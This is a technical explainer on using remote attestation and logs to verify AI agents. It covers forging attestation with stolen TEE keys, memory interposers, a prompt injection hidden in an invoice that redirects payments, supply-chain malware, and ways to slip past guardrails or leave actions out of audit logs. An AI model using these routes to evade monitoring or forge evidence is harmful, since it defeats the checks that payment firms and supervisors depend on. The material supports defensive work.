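Most failed checks at an honest company will probably come from updates. The retailer can avoid many of them by publishing the new reference value, waiting for the verifier to confirm that it has a copy, and then updating and checking one pod before updating the other 49. If somebody forgot to publish a hash, one pod fails and the rest keep working.

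Common formats would make it easier to automate the collection of reference values. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* page lists drafts of CoRIM, a format for publishing these values, and CoSERV, a format that lets a verifier request them from different suppliers.

A reference value can lapse because it reached its end date or because somebody found a flaw in the software, and the payments company should treat these cases differently. If the auditor forgot to renew the guardrail's value, the company could lower the order limit for a week while the auditor renews it. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in the guardrail, a week is far too long. The company should stop accepting the flawed version as soon as a corrected one is available, or sooner if it cannot bear the possible loss.

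Firmware updates need more time, because on a rented server the cloud provider installs them and the retailer can only wait. When the chip maker publishes a fix, the payments company could accept the old version with a warning for 14 days, then refuse it. A serious flaw would justify a shorter deadline.

An unreachable verifier is not evidence of tampering, but an attacker might cause the outage to avoid a failed check. The payments company should first see whether other retailers' checks are failing too. If only one retailer is affected, the problem may be on the retailer's side, and the company has more reason to be strict. A second verifier with the same policy and reference values would let checks continue through many outages. Mihalcea also recommends the passport model when the relying party may be unable to reach the verifier, since the retailer can obtain a signed result beforehand.

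If no verifier responds, the company can allow a grace period for agents whose last result was affirming. For the agent that makes 40 payments a minute, four hours of grace would mean another 9,600 payments, worth €480,000 at €50 each. If the company doesn't want to risk that much, it could accept the orders but delay settlement until the verifier is available again, or settle only payments to suppliers it already knows. Neither rule should extend the grace period for an agent that has already failed a check. A machine that can cause harm by stopping, such as the MRI scanner, needs its own safe reduced mode instead.

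## Allowing for attacks on the hardware that signs

All of the verifier's checks rely on a secret that only the chip should be able to use. In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted such secrets from Intel and AMD processors, or made the processors sign attestations for machines they were not protecting. An operator that could do the same could pass the checks without running the approved agent.

### What a stolen key allows

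An intruder who breaks into one of the retailer's 50 pods can steal that pod's payment credential. The other 49 pods are unaffected, and the retailer can shut down the compromised pod and replace its credential.

A stolen attestation key does more damage. With one, the retailer could run a guardrail with a €100,000 limit on a computer that has no TEE. Whenever the payments company sent a nonce, the retailer would use the stolen key to sign a false report containing that nonce, the approved measurement, recent firmware, debugging switched off and its own public key. All six of the verifier's checks would pass. The retailer could run a hundred such agents, and keep running them after selling the server the key came from. The chip maker can revoke the key, but only once somebody discovers the theft.

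In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a key from an Intel server to attack dstack, a toolkit for running containers under TDX. They ran a language-model interface with no TEE protection, and it still passed both Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation. The NVIDIA evidence came from a GPU in a different computer. Measured software normally checks the GPU, but an attacker who forges the processor report can make it appear that this software is running when it is not.

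*TEE Anchor* points out that the maker's certificate ties a stolen key to the ID of the chip it came from, so every forged report identifies that chip. A verifier should therefore be suspicious if one chip seems to be running agents in three countries.

### Three attacks on memory and one on firmware

Server processors encrypt protected data before sending it to memory. The same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, and the processors do not check whether the data they read back is current. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel accepted weaker encryption to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Attackers can exploit these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the motherboard.

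The first three attacks in the table use interposers. SGX is Intel's older TEE, which protects single programs rather than whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Products | Access needed | Equipment | Result | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | The motherboard and privileged software | Under €50 | Reads and changes protected memory on Intel, falsifies attestation on AMD | Both call it out of scope, and AMD plans no fix |
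| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | The server itself | Under $1,000 | Extracts an attestation key | Intel calls it out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | A memory slot and the core of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Extracts attestation keys on Intel, and a program's signing keys on AMD | Both call it out of scope, and AMD plans no fix |
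| Milan seed extraction (2026) | AMD EPYC 7003 ("Milan") | Full control of the host's software and firmware | None | Extracts the secret behind all of a chip's attestation keys | AMD sees no need to act |

These attacks are cheaper than people had assumed. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of $170,000 for the equipment, which they built from second-hand parts. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a report that TEE.fail takes three minutes. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace. An attacker still needs considerable skill, but the equipment costs far less than a single €10,000 order.

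TEE.fail had different results on Intel and AMD chips because the two makers keep their keys in different places. Intel's signing program keeps its key in main memory, where an interposer can observe the encrypted data. AMD's secure processor does not keep its key there, and the researchers instead took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. That could harm the payments company just as much. If someone took the key that the retailer's agent uses to sign orders, an unapproved agent could sign orders in the approved agent's name even though the attestation report was genuine.

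Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by pointing to a 2021 publication that had already excluded such attacks, and did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of flaws. It also said that an optional memory-integrity mode on newer Xeons could add protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the same position. AMD gave the same reason for declining to fix the two attacks that affected its chips (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025; *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

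Interposers for DDR5 used to be bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) present a compact one that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. On Intel TDX, they used it to switch a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forge its reports. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* puts the cost at under $200.

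### Why Milan's firmware version proves little

AMD designed SEV-SNP so that a chip running old firmware could not pretend to run new firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed, S, from the factory. Firmware versions have security numbers from 0 to 255, and in simplified form the secret for version v is

s_v = H^(255 − v)(S)

which means hashing the seed 255 − v times. A chip on version 4 can get the secret for version 3 by hashing once more, but it cannot reverse the hash to get the secret for version 5. An attacker who takes over a chip running flawed old firmware can therefore sign only as old firmware, and a verifier that requires a recent version will refuse the report.

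Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted S from a Milan chip using software alone. Anyone with S can compute the secret for every version, including versions that AMD has not released. A Milan server running flawed firmware from 2021 could then produce a correctly signed report that lists its firmware as fully up to date. The minimum-version check is still useful for catching updates that an honest operator forgot, but it doesn't stop an operator who wants to deceive.

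The attacker must control the host and be able to replace its firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely. A retailer that rents only a confidential virtual machine cannot do this, but the provider's staff might be able to, and a retailer that owns the server could. Each chip has its own seed, so the attacker must repeat the work for every chip. Firmware updates do not replace the seed, so the previous owner of a second-hand Milan server might already have a copy of it.

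The first of the attack's two stages takes control of the secure processor. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) covers this stage and states that AMD mitigated it in 2021, but does not mention the seed. Shen and Qin report that when they disclosed the second stage, AMD replied that no action was necessary because it depended on the first. This reply is unconvincing because Milan chips still accept the old firmware, so an attacker can reinstall a version from before the fix. AMD relied on the version-dependent keys to expose such a downgrade, and the second stage defeats those keys.

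The result covers the EPYC 7003 series (Milan), AMD's third generation of server chips and the first with SEV-SNP. Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips have an extra check that blocks the first stage, but Shen and Qin did not establish whether those chips also have the weakness behind the second. A verifier can recognise reports from Milan chips by their certificates, and the payments company should refuse them unless it trusts whoever controls the host.

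AMD has problems with software attacks beyond Milan. *Fabricked* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misleads the secure processor while it sets up SEV-SNP's protections, which lets an attacker read protected memory and forge reports. XCA's *Mior* (2026) achieves much the same in a different way, and requires control of the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. The Hacker News reported in November 2026 that AMD would send server makers the firmware update for Mior in December, so many machines probably lack the fix.

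A verifier can normally require a fix by raising the minimum version it accepts, but this doesn't always work. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a physical attack that AMD chose to fix even though it considers such attacks out of scope. On Milan, the update left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so a verifier that checks only that number can't tell whether the fix is installed. AMD lists a separate status bit for the fix.

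### Who is right about physical attacks

AMD and Intel argue that they designed these products for data centres, where the cloud provider guards the building, and never promised protection against somebody with tools and access to the motherboard. Critics answer that many relying parties use TEEs because they don't trust the operator, who may own the machine.

The makers are right in the case of a retailer that rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud provider. The payments company is mainly worried about the retailer, which cannot enter the data centre. A technician could install an interposer, and KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible threats. But a provider has little reason to risk its reputation to help one retailer raise its order limit.

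The critics are right when the party under suspicion can open the server's case. A hospital that holds a developer's encrypted weights on its own server can do this, and so can a retailer with a server in its back office. So can an AI company that runs its safety tests in its own data centre, if a regulator wants proof that the monitoring software has loaded. Renting space in someone else's data centre does not rule this out, because customers can often visit their own racks.

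The problem is clearest in cryptocurrency networks, because some let anybody join with a machine that passes attestation. Chuang and colleagues examined BuilderNet, which assembles Ethereum transactions inside TDX and processes millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. The machines on the Secret network all share one master key, and a private key from a single machine was enough to obtain it. The payments company should therefore give each agent its own credential, so that a break-in at one shop does not expose the rest.

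Intel advises relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. This is sensible, but a standard attestation report doesn't contain that information. The report certifies what code is running but not where, as *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Proving whose machine it is

Rezabek and colleagues add evidence from a TPM whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. The TPM and the TDX processor record some of the same start-up measurements, so a verifier can compare them and detect a quote from another machine. If the payments company rents a virtual machine, it relies on the provider to run the software TPM honestly. A whole rented server has a physical TPM, which also measures the host's software. AMD's chips lack the registers needed for the comparison.

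The security argument holds only if nobody can forge the processor's report. A retailer with a stolen Intel key could probably rent a machine in the approved data centre, obtain a genuine TPM quote there, and forge a matching processor report. The verifier should therefore also check that the chip's ID belongs to the provider.

Ownership endorsements make that check directly. Intel's version is a certificate in which a machine's owner signs the machine's ID. AMD gives registered cloud providers their own signing key, so a report signed with it shows which provider the machine belongs to. But Shen and Qin note that AMD uses the ordinary signing key to protect this one when delivering it to the chip, so it may be no safer on Milan.

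*TEE Anchor* extends the idea to Intel, AMD and Arm chips, and any organisation can use it. The organisation issues a certificate for each of its chips, and the verifier compares the ID in the certificate with the ID in the chip's evidence. A report forged with a key from the retailer's back office would fail, because the cloud provider never certified that chip. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker. The check added about five milliseconds on Intel machines. The Arm tests used an emulator because no suitable hardware was on sale.

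The value of an endorsement depends on who gives it. If a hospital signs a certificate for its own server, the model developer learns only that the server belongs to the hospital, which the developer already knew. An outside party would have to vouch for the server's room and its lock. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, attempts something similar with a shared registry that links chips to physical locations. Alliance members may inspect machines in person, and a majority must approve each entry.

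The payments company could also demand evidence from two independent makers' chips, for example by having the retailer run the guardrail on both an Intel machine and an AMD machine, with each signing every order. A thief with an Intel key could then forge only one of the two signatures. But Battering RAM and DDRop affect both makers' chips, so a retailer that owned both machines might defeat both with similar equipment. Placing the machines with two cloud providers would add more protection than buying two brands. If the second machine doubled the yearly cost of the proof to $60,000, the earlier break-even loss would rise from $10 million to $20 million, unless that machine caught more tampering.

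| Remedy | Whom the payments company must newly trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of Cloud | The cloud provider, and the TPM's maker if the TPM is a physical chip | Forged processor reports, unless the verifier also checks the chip's ID |
| AMD's key for cloud providers | The cloud provider, and AMD's service that manages the keys | Machines outside registered clouds |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | The machine's owner | An owner who is the suspect |
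| TEE Anchor | The organisation that certifies the chips | Keys stolen before the machine arrived, or by the organisation's own staff |
| Shared registry | A majority of the registry's members | A machine that somebody moves after the inspection |
| Two makers | The second maker and the second machine's host | Flaws that both makers share |

The location checks would not stop Mior or the Milan attack if the provider's administrators carried it out, because the machine would be where it should be. To guard against this, the payments company needs rules on processor generations and updates.

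### If a signature scheme fails

All these remedies and the chip makers' certificates use digital signatures. A powerful enough quantum computer could break many of the signature schemes in use today, so governments already encourage a switch to schemes designed to resist quantum computers.

A broken signature scheme would be worse than a stolen key. To steal a key, an attacker needs access to a particular machine. If the scheme failed badly enough, an attacker could work out private keys from public ones, which are in certificates that anyone can download. The attacker could then forge reports for chips in a guarded data centre without going near them and, with the maker's root key, certify chips that do not exist.

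Revoking keys would not help much, because a new key under the same scheme would be just as weak. Makers would have to move to another scheme, but some chips check their first firmware with code that nobody can change after manufacture. Evidence from two makers would add nothing if both used the broken scheme. The auditor's signature on reference values and the agent's signature on each order might fail too.

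Hashes could still be sound, since they work differently. An approved program would still have the same measurement, but the payments company could no longer tell whether a chip had reported it. Old reports would also become doubtful, because someone could forge a new one and backdate it. The payments company could still rely on an old report if it had stored its own copy before the break, or if a transparency log had recorded the report's hash by then and outsiders had kept copies of the log.

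To prepare for this, the contract should list the signature scheme used at every step, from the maker's root certificate to the agent's orders, and require the retailer to replace, by an agreed date, any scheme that the authorities withdraw. The payments company should keep its own limit on order size even when every report passes, because that limit doesn't depend on any signature from the retailer's machine.

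## Adding evidence of what the agent did

An attacker does not need to forge a report if the approved software does the damage. The retailer's agent may follow instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice, an approved release may contain malicious code, or the model may misread a price list and order twelve pallets of paper instead of twelve boxes. In each case, every measurement still matches its reference value, so the payments company also needs evidence of what the agent did.

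### Instructions in an invoice

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text and does not reliably tell them apart. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains an instruction in white type to send all future payments to a new bank account. Like any prompt injection, this leaves the approved files unchanged, so attestation would not detect it. The invoice itself has no reference value to check it against, because every invoice is different.

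*Attestation is All You Need* describes the result as a hijacked authorised agent, which already has valid credentials and so doesn't have to break in. It can also leak data through its encrypted connection to the model provider, which network monitors cannot read and the operator has to allow. Including a hash of each input in the evidence lets investigators identify the hostile invoice later, but stopping the payment requires a different control, such as a list of suppliers' bank details that the agent cannot edit.

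### A malicious release with a valid hash

Many agents use LiteLLM, a software library and gateway that passes requests to models from different providers. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious versions searched each machine they were installed on for cloud keys, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, and sent what they found to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack to PyPI, found that version 1.82.8 contained a file that ran automatically, even if the agent never used the library. LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in their build system.

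What attestation would have reported depends on how the retailer installed the library and who approved it.

| Retailer's situation | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| The server updates itself from the approved 1.82.6 to 1.82.8, and the evidence covers Python libraries | Mismatch |
| The server makes the same update, but the evidence covers only what the machine loaded at launch | Match, because the library arrived later |
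| The retailer builds a new agent release during the 40 minutes and approves its hash | Match |
| The retailer's settings allow only version 1.82.6 | Match, and the malicious code never arrives |

A mismatch would have kept the payment credential off the machine. But the malicious code could run before the payments company saw any evidence, so it could have stolen cloud keys already on the machine.

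It would have been worse if the retailer had approved its own release, because the hardware report, the signature and the transparency log entry would all have been genuine. This could easily happen if the retailer approves everything except the guardrail each week. The log would at least help investigators find out which machines had run that release.

Checking where the library came from would have helped, because the attacker bypassed LiteLLM's official build process and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. The public source code stayed clean, so comparing the package with it would have exposed the difference. LiteLLM later made this comparison for releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6.

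That check is less reliable when attackers take over the build process. In May 2026, a self-spreading program compromised more than 170 packages. CERT.UG, Uganda's computer emergency response team, reports that the program hijacked legitimate build systems and produced the first malicious packages with valid build records on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The records met level 3 of SLSA, a grading scheme for build security, and correctly identified the build system, even though the code was malicious.

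The same campaign reached Guardrails AI, a framework for building AI applications. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail*, an attacker published a malicious version on 11 May, and researchers identified it within about two hours. The security company Gurucul traces the attack to an employee's stolen access token. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026) lists the package as one that steals credentials and spreads to other packages it can reach. If the retailer had built its guardrail on that version and published the hash, attestation would have proved that the server was running the published guardrail, which contained the malicious code.

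A waiting period would have prevented both incidents. If the retailer had approved new library versions only after seven days, other people would have found the malicious code first. The wait would also delay security fixes, so urgent ones need a separate review. It would not stop an attacker whose code does nothing suspicious for a month.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

A developer may also advertise a guardrail and then skip it to save time or money. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* tests a way to show users of an online agent that a particular guardrail checked the answer they received. The guardrail is public, but the developer's agent stays private:

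1. A public program containing the guardrail starts inside a TEE, which measures it.
2. The developer loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
3. The public program handles all traffic between the agent and its model, and applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and responses.
4. The TEE signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of the user's question and the agent's response.
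5. The user works out the expected measurement from the public source code and compares the two.

The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and answer messages on its owner's behalf, with GPT-5.1 as the model. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, so users must trust Amazon's hypervisor to measure the code correctly. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed report in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification caught every change. Hashes and signatures should catch such changes, so the result mainly shows that the researchers had combined them correctly.

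| Task | In the TEE | On an ordinary machine | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Responses to the safety test messages | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Responses to factual questions | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Signing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5. The researchers attribute the slower responses to encryption and network relays inside the TEE. The percentages are rough because times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1,663 milliseconds around the 2,828-millisecond average.

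The TEE machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary machine that could run OpenClaw. Over a year, that is about $1,680 instead of $91. The TEE machine is larger because a Nitro enclave must hold the guardrail's entire runtime in memory. A retailer that already rented a large machine would face a smaller increase.

A guardrail that ran may still have missed the problem. On unsafe content, Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 0.59 (the share of its alarms that were correct) and a recall of 0.54 (the share of unsafe content it found). The F1 score combines the two:

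F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

At these rates, the guardrail would raise about 38 false alarms and catch 54 of 100 unsafe messages. It would miss the other 46, and each of those would come with a valid proof.

The researchers therefore warn developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can test wordings on a copy until one gets harmful advice past it. A private agent that can run commands inside the TEE might also bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest restricting the private part to text such as prompts. Llama Guard and GPT-5.1 ran on outside services, so the evidence shows that the approved program called them, but not which models answered. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signed report covered the response but not the question, so a dishonest developer could present a signed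 "No" as the answer to a different question.

The accuracy problem hardly affects the retailer's €10,000 limit, because a simple program can compare two numbers reliably. It would affect a guardrail that used a model to spot suspicious invoices.

### Checking actions against the authorised job

*Attestation is All You Need* presents AEGIS, a system that checks whether an agent's actions fit the job its user authorised. AEGIS does not try to keep hostile instructions away from the agent.

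Each job has a profile listing the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, how much data it may send, and whether it may share data with other agents. The user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so a hijacked agent cannot substitute a more permissive one.

While the job runs, small programs in the core of the operating system record each time the agent opens a file, connects to an address or starts a program. A collector on the machine signs this evidence every second and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, remove its access to files, pause it, or end it and revoke its credentials. The verifier also compares agents with one another, since one agent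 could leave data in a shared file for another to send out.

The researchers staged four attacks on a 256-core server: instructions hidden in a shared data file, instructions in a temporary folder open to other users, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to smuggle data out. They ran each attack three times, and AEGIS detected all twelve. Detection took about 500 milliseconds because the attacks began halfway through the one-second reporting interval. By then, the agents had typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. Reporting every 100 milliseconds cut the delay to 50 milliseconds, and reporting every ten seconds raised it to five seconds. The verifier used less than 0.055% of processor time at the one-second setting, but file reads were 28% slower in a stress test of the monitoring programs.

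The researchers also replayed the four attacks against other defences. Network leak detection, file auditing and a strict sandbox each caught two, and software that analysed each agent separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four with all of its specialised checks switched on, but missed one when any of those checks was removed. One of the checks, which looks for known injection patterns, is off by default.

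AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total, but that is too few actions to establish a low false-alarm rate. If each action independently had a 6.9% chance of causing a false alarm, AEGIS would still raise none in 42 actions about 5% of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that AEGIS depends on the quality of its profiles, which is a serious limit for payments. The purchasing agent's profile has to let it contact the payments company. AEGIS can record that the agent sent 500 bytes there, but it does not read the encrypted order, so a payment to a thief looks much like a payment to a paper supplier. AEGIS also reacts after the agent has acted, and 519 bytes is enough for a password or a short payment order.

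Software signs the evidence, not a security chip, and the design assumes that the operating system and the collector are trustworthy. A dishonest retailer with administrator rights could tamper with both. The payments company would therefore need ordinary attestation of the monitoring software before relying on AEGIS. The researchers attacked agents on only one machine and used simulations to estimate the overhead with up to 500 agents.

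### Recording one order

Laws that require logs often don't specify how to protect them. An action record adds that protection and can show on whose authority the agent acted. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes signed and linked records in outside custody. Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, adds a tie to the machine's attestation. Together, they would handle a €900 order for paper like this:

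1. A recording program beside the agent writes entry 57. It contains hashes of the retailer's authorisation, the order and the outcome, along with the time and a hash of the machine's latest attestation evidence.
2. The program links the entry to entry 56 with a hash.
3. It has the entry and the link signed together, with a key that the agent cannot reach.
4. The machine's security chip signs fresh evidence that covers entry 57, so nobody can pair a forged entry with genuine evidence.
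5. The program sends the entry to a custodian independent of the retailer. The custodian checks it, adds it to a log from which nobody may delete anything, and returns a signed receipt.

In Emirdag's draft, the link in step 2 is

C₅₇ = H(H(entry 57) || C₅₆ || time || agent's name)

where H is SHA-256 and C₅₆ is the previous entry's link. An auditor recomputes the entry's hash, recomputes the link, checks the signature and confirms that the entry's number is one higher than the last. The auditor needs the retailer's public key and the previous link, but not the retailer's cooperation.

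Step 4 changes how the verifier uses reference values. If the machine extends a TPM register with every entry, the register takes a new value each time, and nobody can publish that value in advance. Sokolov's solution is to publish the approved value from before the entry. The verifier extends that value with the entry's hash and compares the result with the signed register.

Sokolov tested the platform side with a software TPM and Veraison, an open-source verifier. Veraison accepted the correct evidence and rejected both a changed outcome and a report with one altered byte. However, its standard TPM check did not compare the nonce, so it could have accepted an old report. A payments company that installs a ready-made verifier should test whether it rejects old reports.

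An entry tied to the machine can still be false. Sokolov stresses that the tie connects the recorder's own account to a machine in a known state, but that nobody has independently observed the action. A machine that has not been tampered with can also make a payment that nobody authorised, so the payments company has to check the supplier, the amount and the authorisation separately.

Hashing also hides less than it seems to. Somebody who suspects the retailer paid a certain supplier €900 can hash that guess and compare the result with the recorded hash. Mixing a secret random number into each hash prevents this.

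### Three drafts for three kinds of record

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a format for whole conversations, which complements the two drafts on individual actions.

| | Birkholz and colleagues | Emirdag | Sokolov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A whole conversation | One consequential action | One action and the machine's state |
| Main contents | Messages, tool calls, results, system events and any available reasoning | Action, authority, outcome and tool calls | Hashes of the action, authority, outcome and machine evidence |
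| Protection | One signature on the whole record | A signature and hash link for each entry | Integrity protection required but method undecided, hash link optional |
| Outside custody | Supported | Required | Left to other standards |
| Tie to attestation | Intended | None specified | Central purpose |
| Latest version | 31 August 2026 | April 2026, expired 15 October | 31 August 2026, expires 4 March 2027 |

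The conversation format would be the most useful for investigating the hostile invoice, because it preserves the text the agent read and the tool calls that followed. But a single signature at the end cannot reveal changes made before signing. The model's recorded reasoning may also differ from whatever produced the action, a limitation stated in the draft.

For routine orders, the payments company would do better to combine Emirdag's entries with Sokolov's way of tying them to the machine. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, publishes the underlying record format, so it has an interest in seeing the format adopted. All three drafts are individual proposals, and competing ones exist, so a contract should copy the fields it needs.

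The contract should also shorten one of Emirdag's time limits. The draft lets the recorder wait up to 300 seconds before sending an entry to the custodian. An agent that makes 40 payments a minute could complete 200 in that time, and an intruder could delete the entries for those payments before the custodian had a copy.

### The order that nobody recorded

Suppose the retailer's log contains entries 1 to 59. A hash chain reveals some changes to it but not others.

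| Change to the log | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Somebody edits entry 57 | The link in entry 58 no longer fits |
| Somebody deletes entry 57 | The link breaks and a number is missing |
| The retailer edits entry 57, then rebuilds and signs all later entries again | A custodian's receipt from before the change |
| Somebody deletes entries 58 and 59 | The custodian's copy or receipt |
| The retailer shows two auditors different logs | The custodian's single log |
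| The recorder never writes an entry for an order | Nothing in the chain or the custodian's log |

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) also relies on an outside log to expose a chain that is missing its end or has two conflicting versions. The custodian cannot expose the omission of an order that never reached it. If the recorder skips an order after entry 57, the next order becomes entry 58 and the chain looks intact. Emirdag suggests that a gap in the numbers would be evidence of suppression even if the recorder were compromised, but a compromised recorder need not leave a gap. TRACE's count of tool calls has the same weakness.

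Attestation can make it harder to leave actions out of the log. The payments company could release its credential only to a measured program that logs each order before sending it. The agent would have no other way to submit orders, so it could not keep one out of the log unless somebody found a flaw in that program or attacked its memory.

The payments company can also compare the log with its own records. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a design in which the user, the agent and the outside service each keep records, linked by a shared identifier. The service records the requests it receives, regardless of what the agent reports. If the payments company received 40 orders on Tuesday and the retailer's log contains 38, either the agent placed two orders without recording them or somebody else used its credential.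 If the log contains an order that the company never received, the order got lost or the entry is false. When both sides have the order but the hashes differ, they can compare the amount and the bank account.

To make this work for other auditors too, the payments company should return a signed receipt for every order and register the receipt's hash with a custodian. The retailer can then prove that the company accepted an order, and neither side can remove it from the history unnoticed.

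This comparison covers only actions that reach a party willing to keep honest records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. The payments company cannot see orders that the agent places through a rival. If a hijacked agent sends the retailer's customer list to a thief's server, the thief will not issue a receipt, so the retailer has to catch or block that connection on its own network.

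## Setting a proportionate requirement: three worked examples

A relying party that asks for proof has to word the demand so that both sides read it the same way. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a method from financial auditing for this. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the two sides agree on the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that will settle the claim, who writes each record, and the rule for deciding. The claim "Every payment the agent made in March passed version 3 of the guardrail" can be checked this way because it names the policy version, the actions and the period, which "Our agent is safe" does not.

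Zhao's rule allows three verdicts. Records support a claim only if they capture every relevant action and all those actions complied. A single proven violation contradicts the claim. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm promises that a person approves every e-mail with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one e-mail, the agent's log shows that somebody clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval. If that server's log is complete, this e-mail contradicts the firm's claim for the whole month. For another e-mail, the firm has lost the server's log, so nobody can tell whether a person approved it. A requirement should specify in advance who bears the consequences when the records can't settle the question, and the choice depends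 on what powers the relying party has.

### Supervisors and counterparties

A bank supervisor can visit premises, demand records and impose penalties. It may also oversee the bank's outside service providers. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) lists this among the agency's functions, "when applicable". A customer or model owner has a contract and the power to refuse. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* assumes that organisations whose agents deal with each other have no common authority.

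These powers affect how often each party needs to check. Suppose an inspector has a one-in-thirty chance of arriving on any given day. The chance of catching somebody who runs altered software for a week is

1 − (29/30)⁷ = 21%

With a fine of $10 million, the expected penalty is $2.1 million, which should deter a bank that stands to gain $500,000. The same 21% chance of detection is almost useless to a customer if an altered agent copies its trade secrets on the first day. The supervisor can therefore rely on saved evidence and request it when it has a reason to, but the customer needs a check before it hands anything over. If the evidence is inconclusive, the supervisor can investigate and penalise the bank for poor records, while the customer should not release the key.

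The three drafts below are original proposals that no regulator, company or standards body has adopted. Their time limits are starting points for negotiation.

### A bank supervisor and a payment agent

A bank uses an agent to release payments for business customers, and runs it on confidential virtual machines rented from a cloud provider.

| Item | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Layers | Firmware, operating system, agent program, guardrail with its settings, tool list and access policy. For a model hosted elsewhere, its provider and name |
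| Accepted evidence | A hardware-signed report from each machine, or equivalent evidence that the supervisor has agreed to |
| Maximum age | One saved report a day. A new one within four hours of a request, and before payments resume after an incident |
| Verifier | A team at the bank that does not run the agent. The supervisor may repeat any check |
| Records | Reports, event logs, reference values and the name of whoever approved each value, kept for two years |
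| Response to failure | The machine stops releasing payments. The bank notifies the supervisor within 24 hours unless it can show that an approved update caused the failure |
| Not to ask for | A live feed of evidence, copies of model weights, or a particular maker's chip |

The saved reports matter most after something has gone wrong. If a customer complains on 14 May that the agent made a forbidden payment on 2 May, an inspection will show only what the machine runs now, but the report from 2 May shows what it had loaded then. If that report matches, the supervisor can investigate other explanations, such as a change in memory or a mistake by the approved agent.

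A bank that chooses its own nonces could collect a month of good reports in one afternoon. Each nonce should therefore include an unpredictable number that an outside service publishes that day, which shows that the report was not made earlier. The bank should also send a hash of each report that day to an outside custodian, whose receipt shows that the report was not made later.

The supervisor would have to employ people to watch a live feed, and after a loss the bank could argue that the supervisor had seen every report and raised no objection.

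The OCC's framework is non-binding, so an American examiner could not use it to impose this draft requirement. But according to Morrison Foerster, the factors a bank may weigh under the framework include reversibility and the scope of an agent's permissions. An agent that only prepares payments for an employee to release would not need to meet this requirement.

### A customer and a supplier's fifty pods

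An engineering company sends confidential drawings to a software supplier, whose agents run in fifty pods and check the drawings for errors. The company encrypts the drawings and releases keys to the pods.

| Item | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Layers | Firmware, operating system, every container image in the pod, start-up settings, guardrail, tool list and the rules that block command shells |
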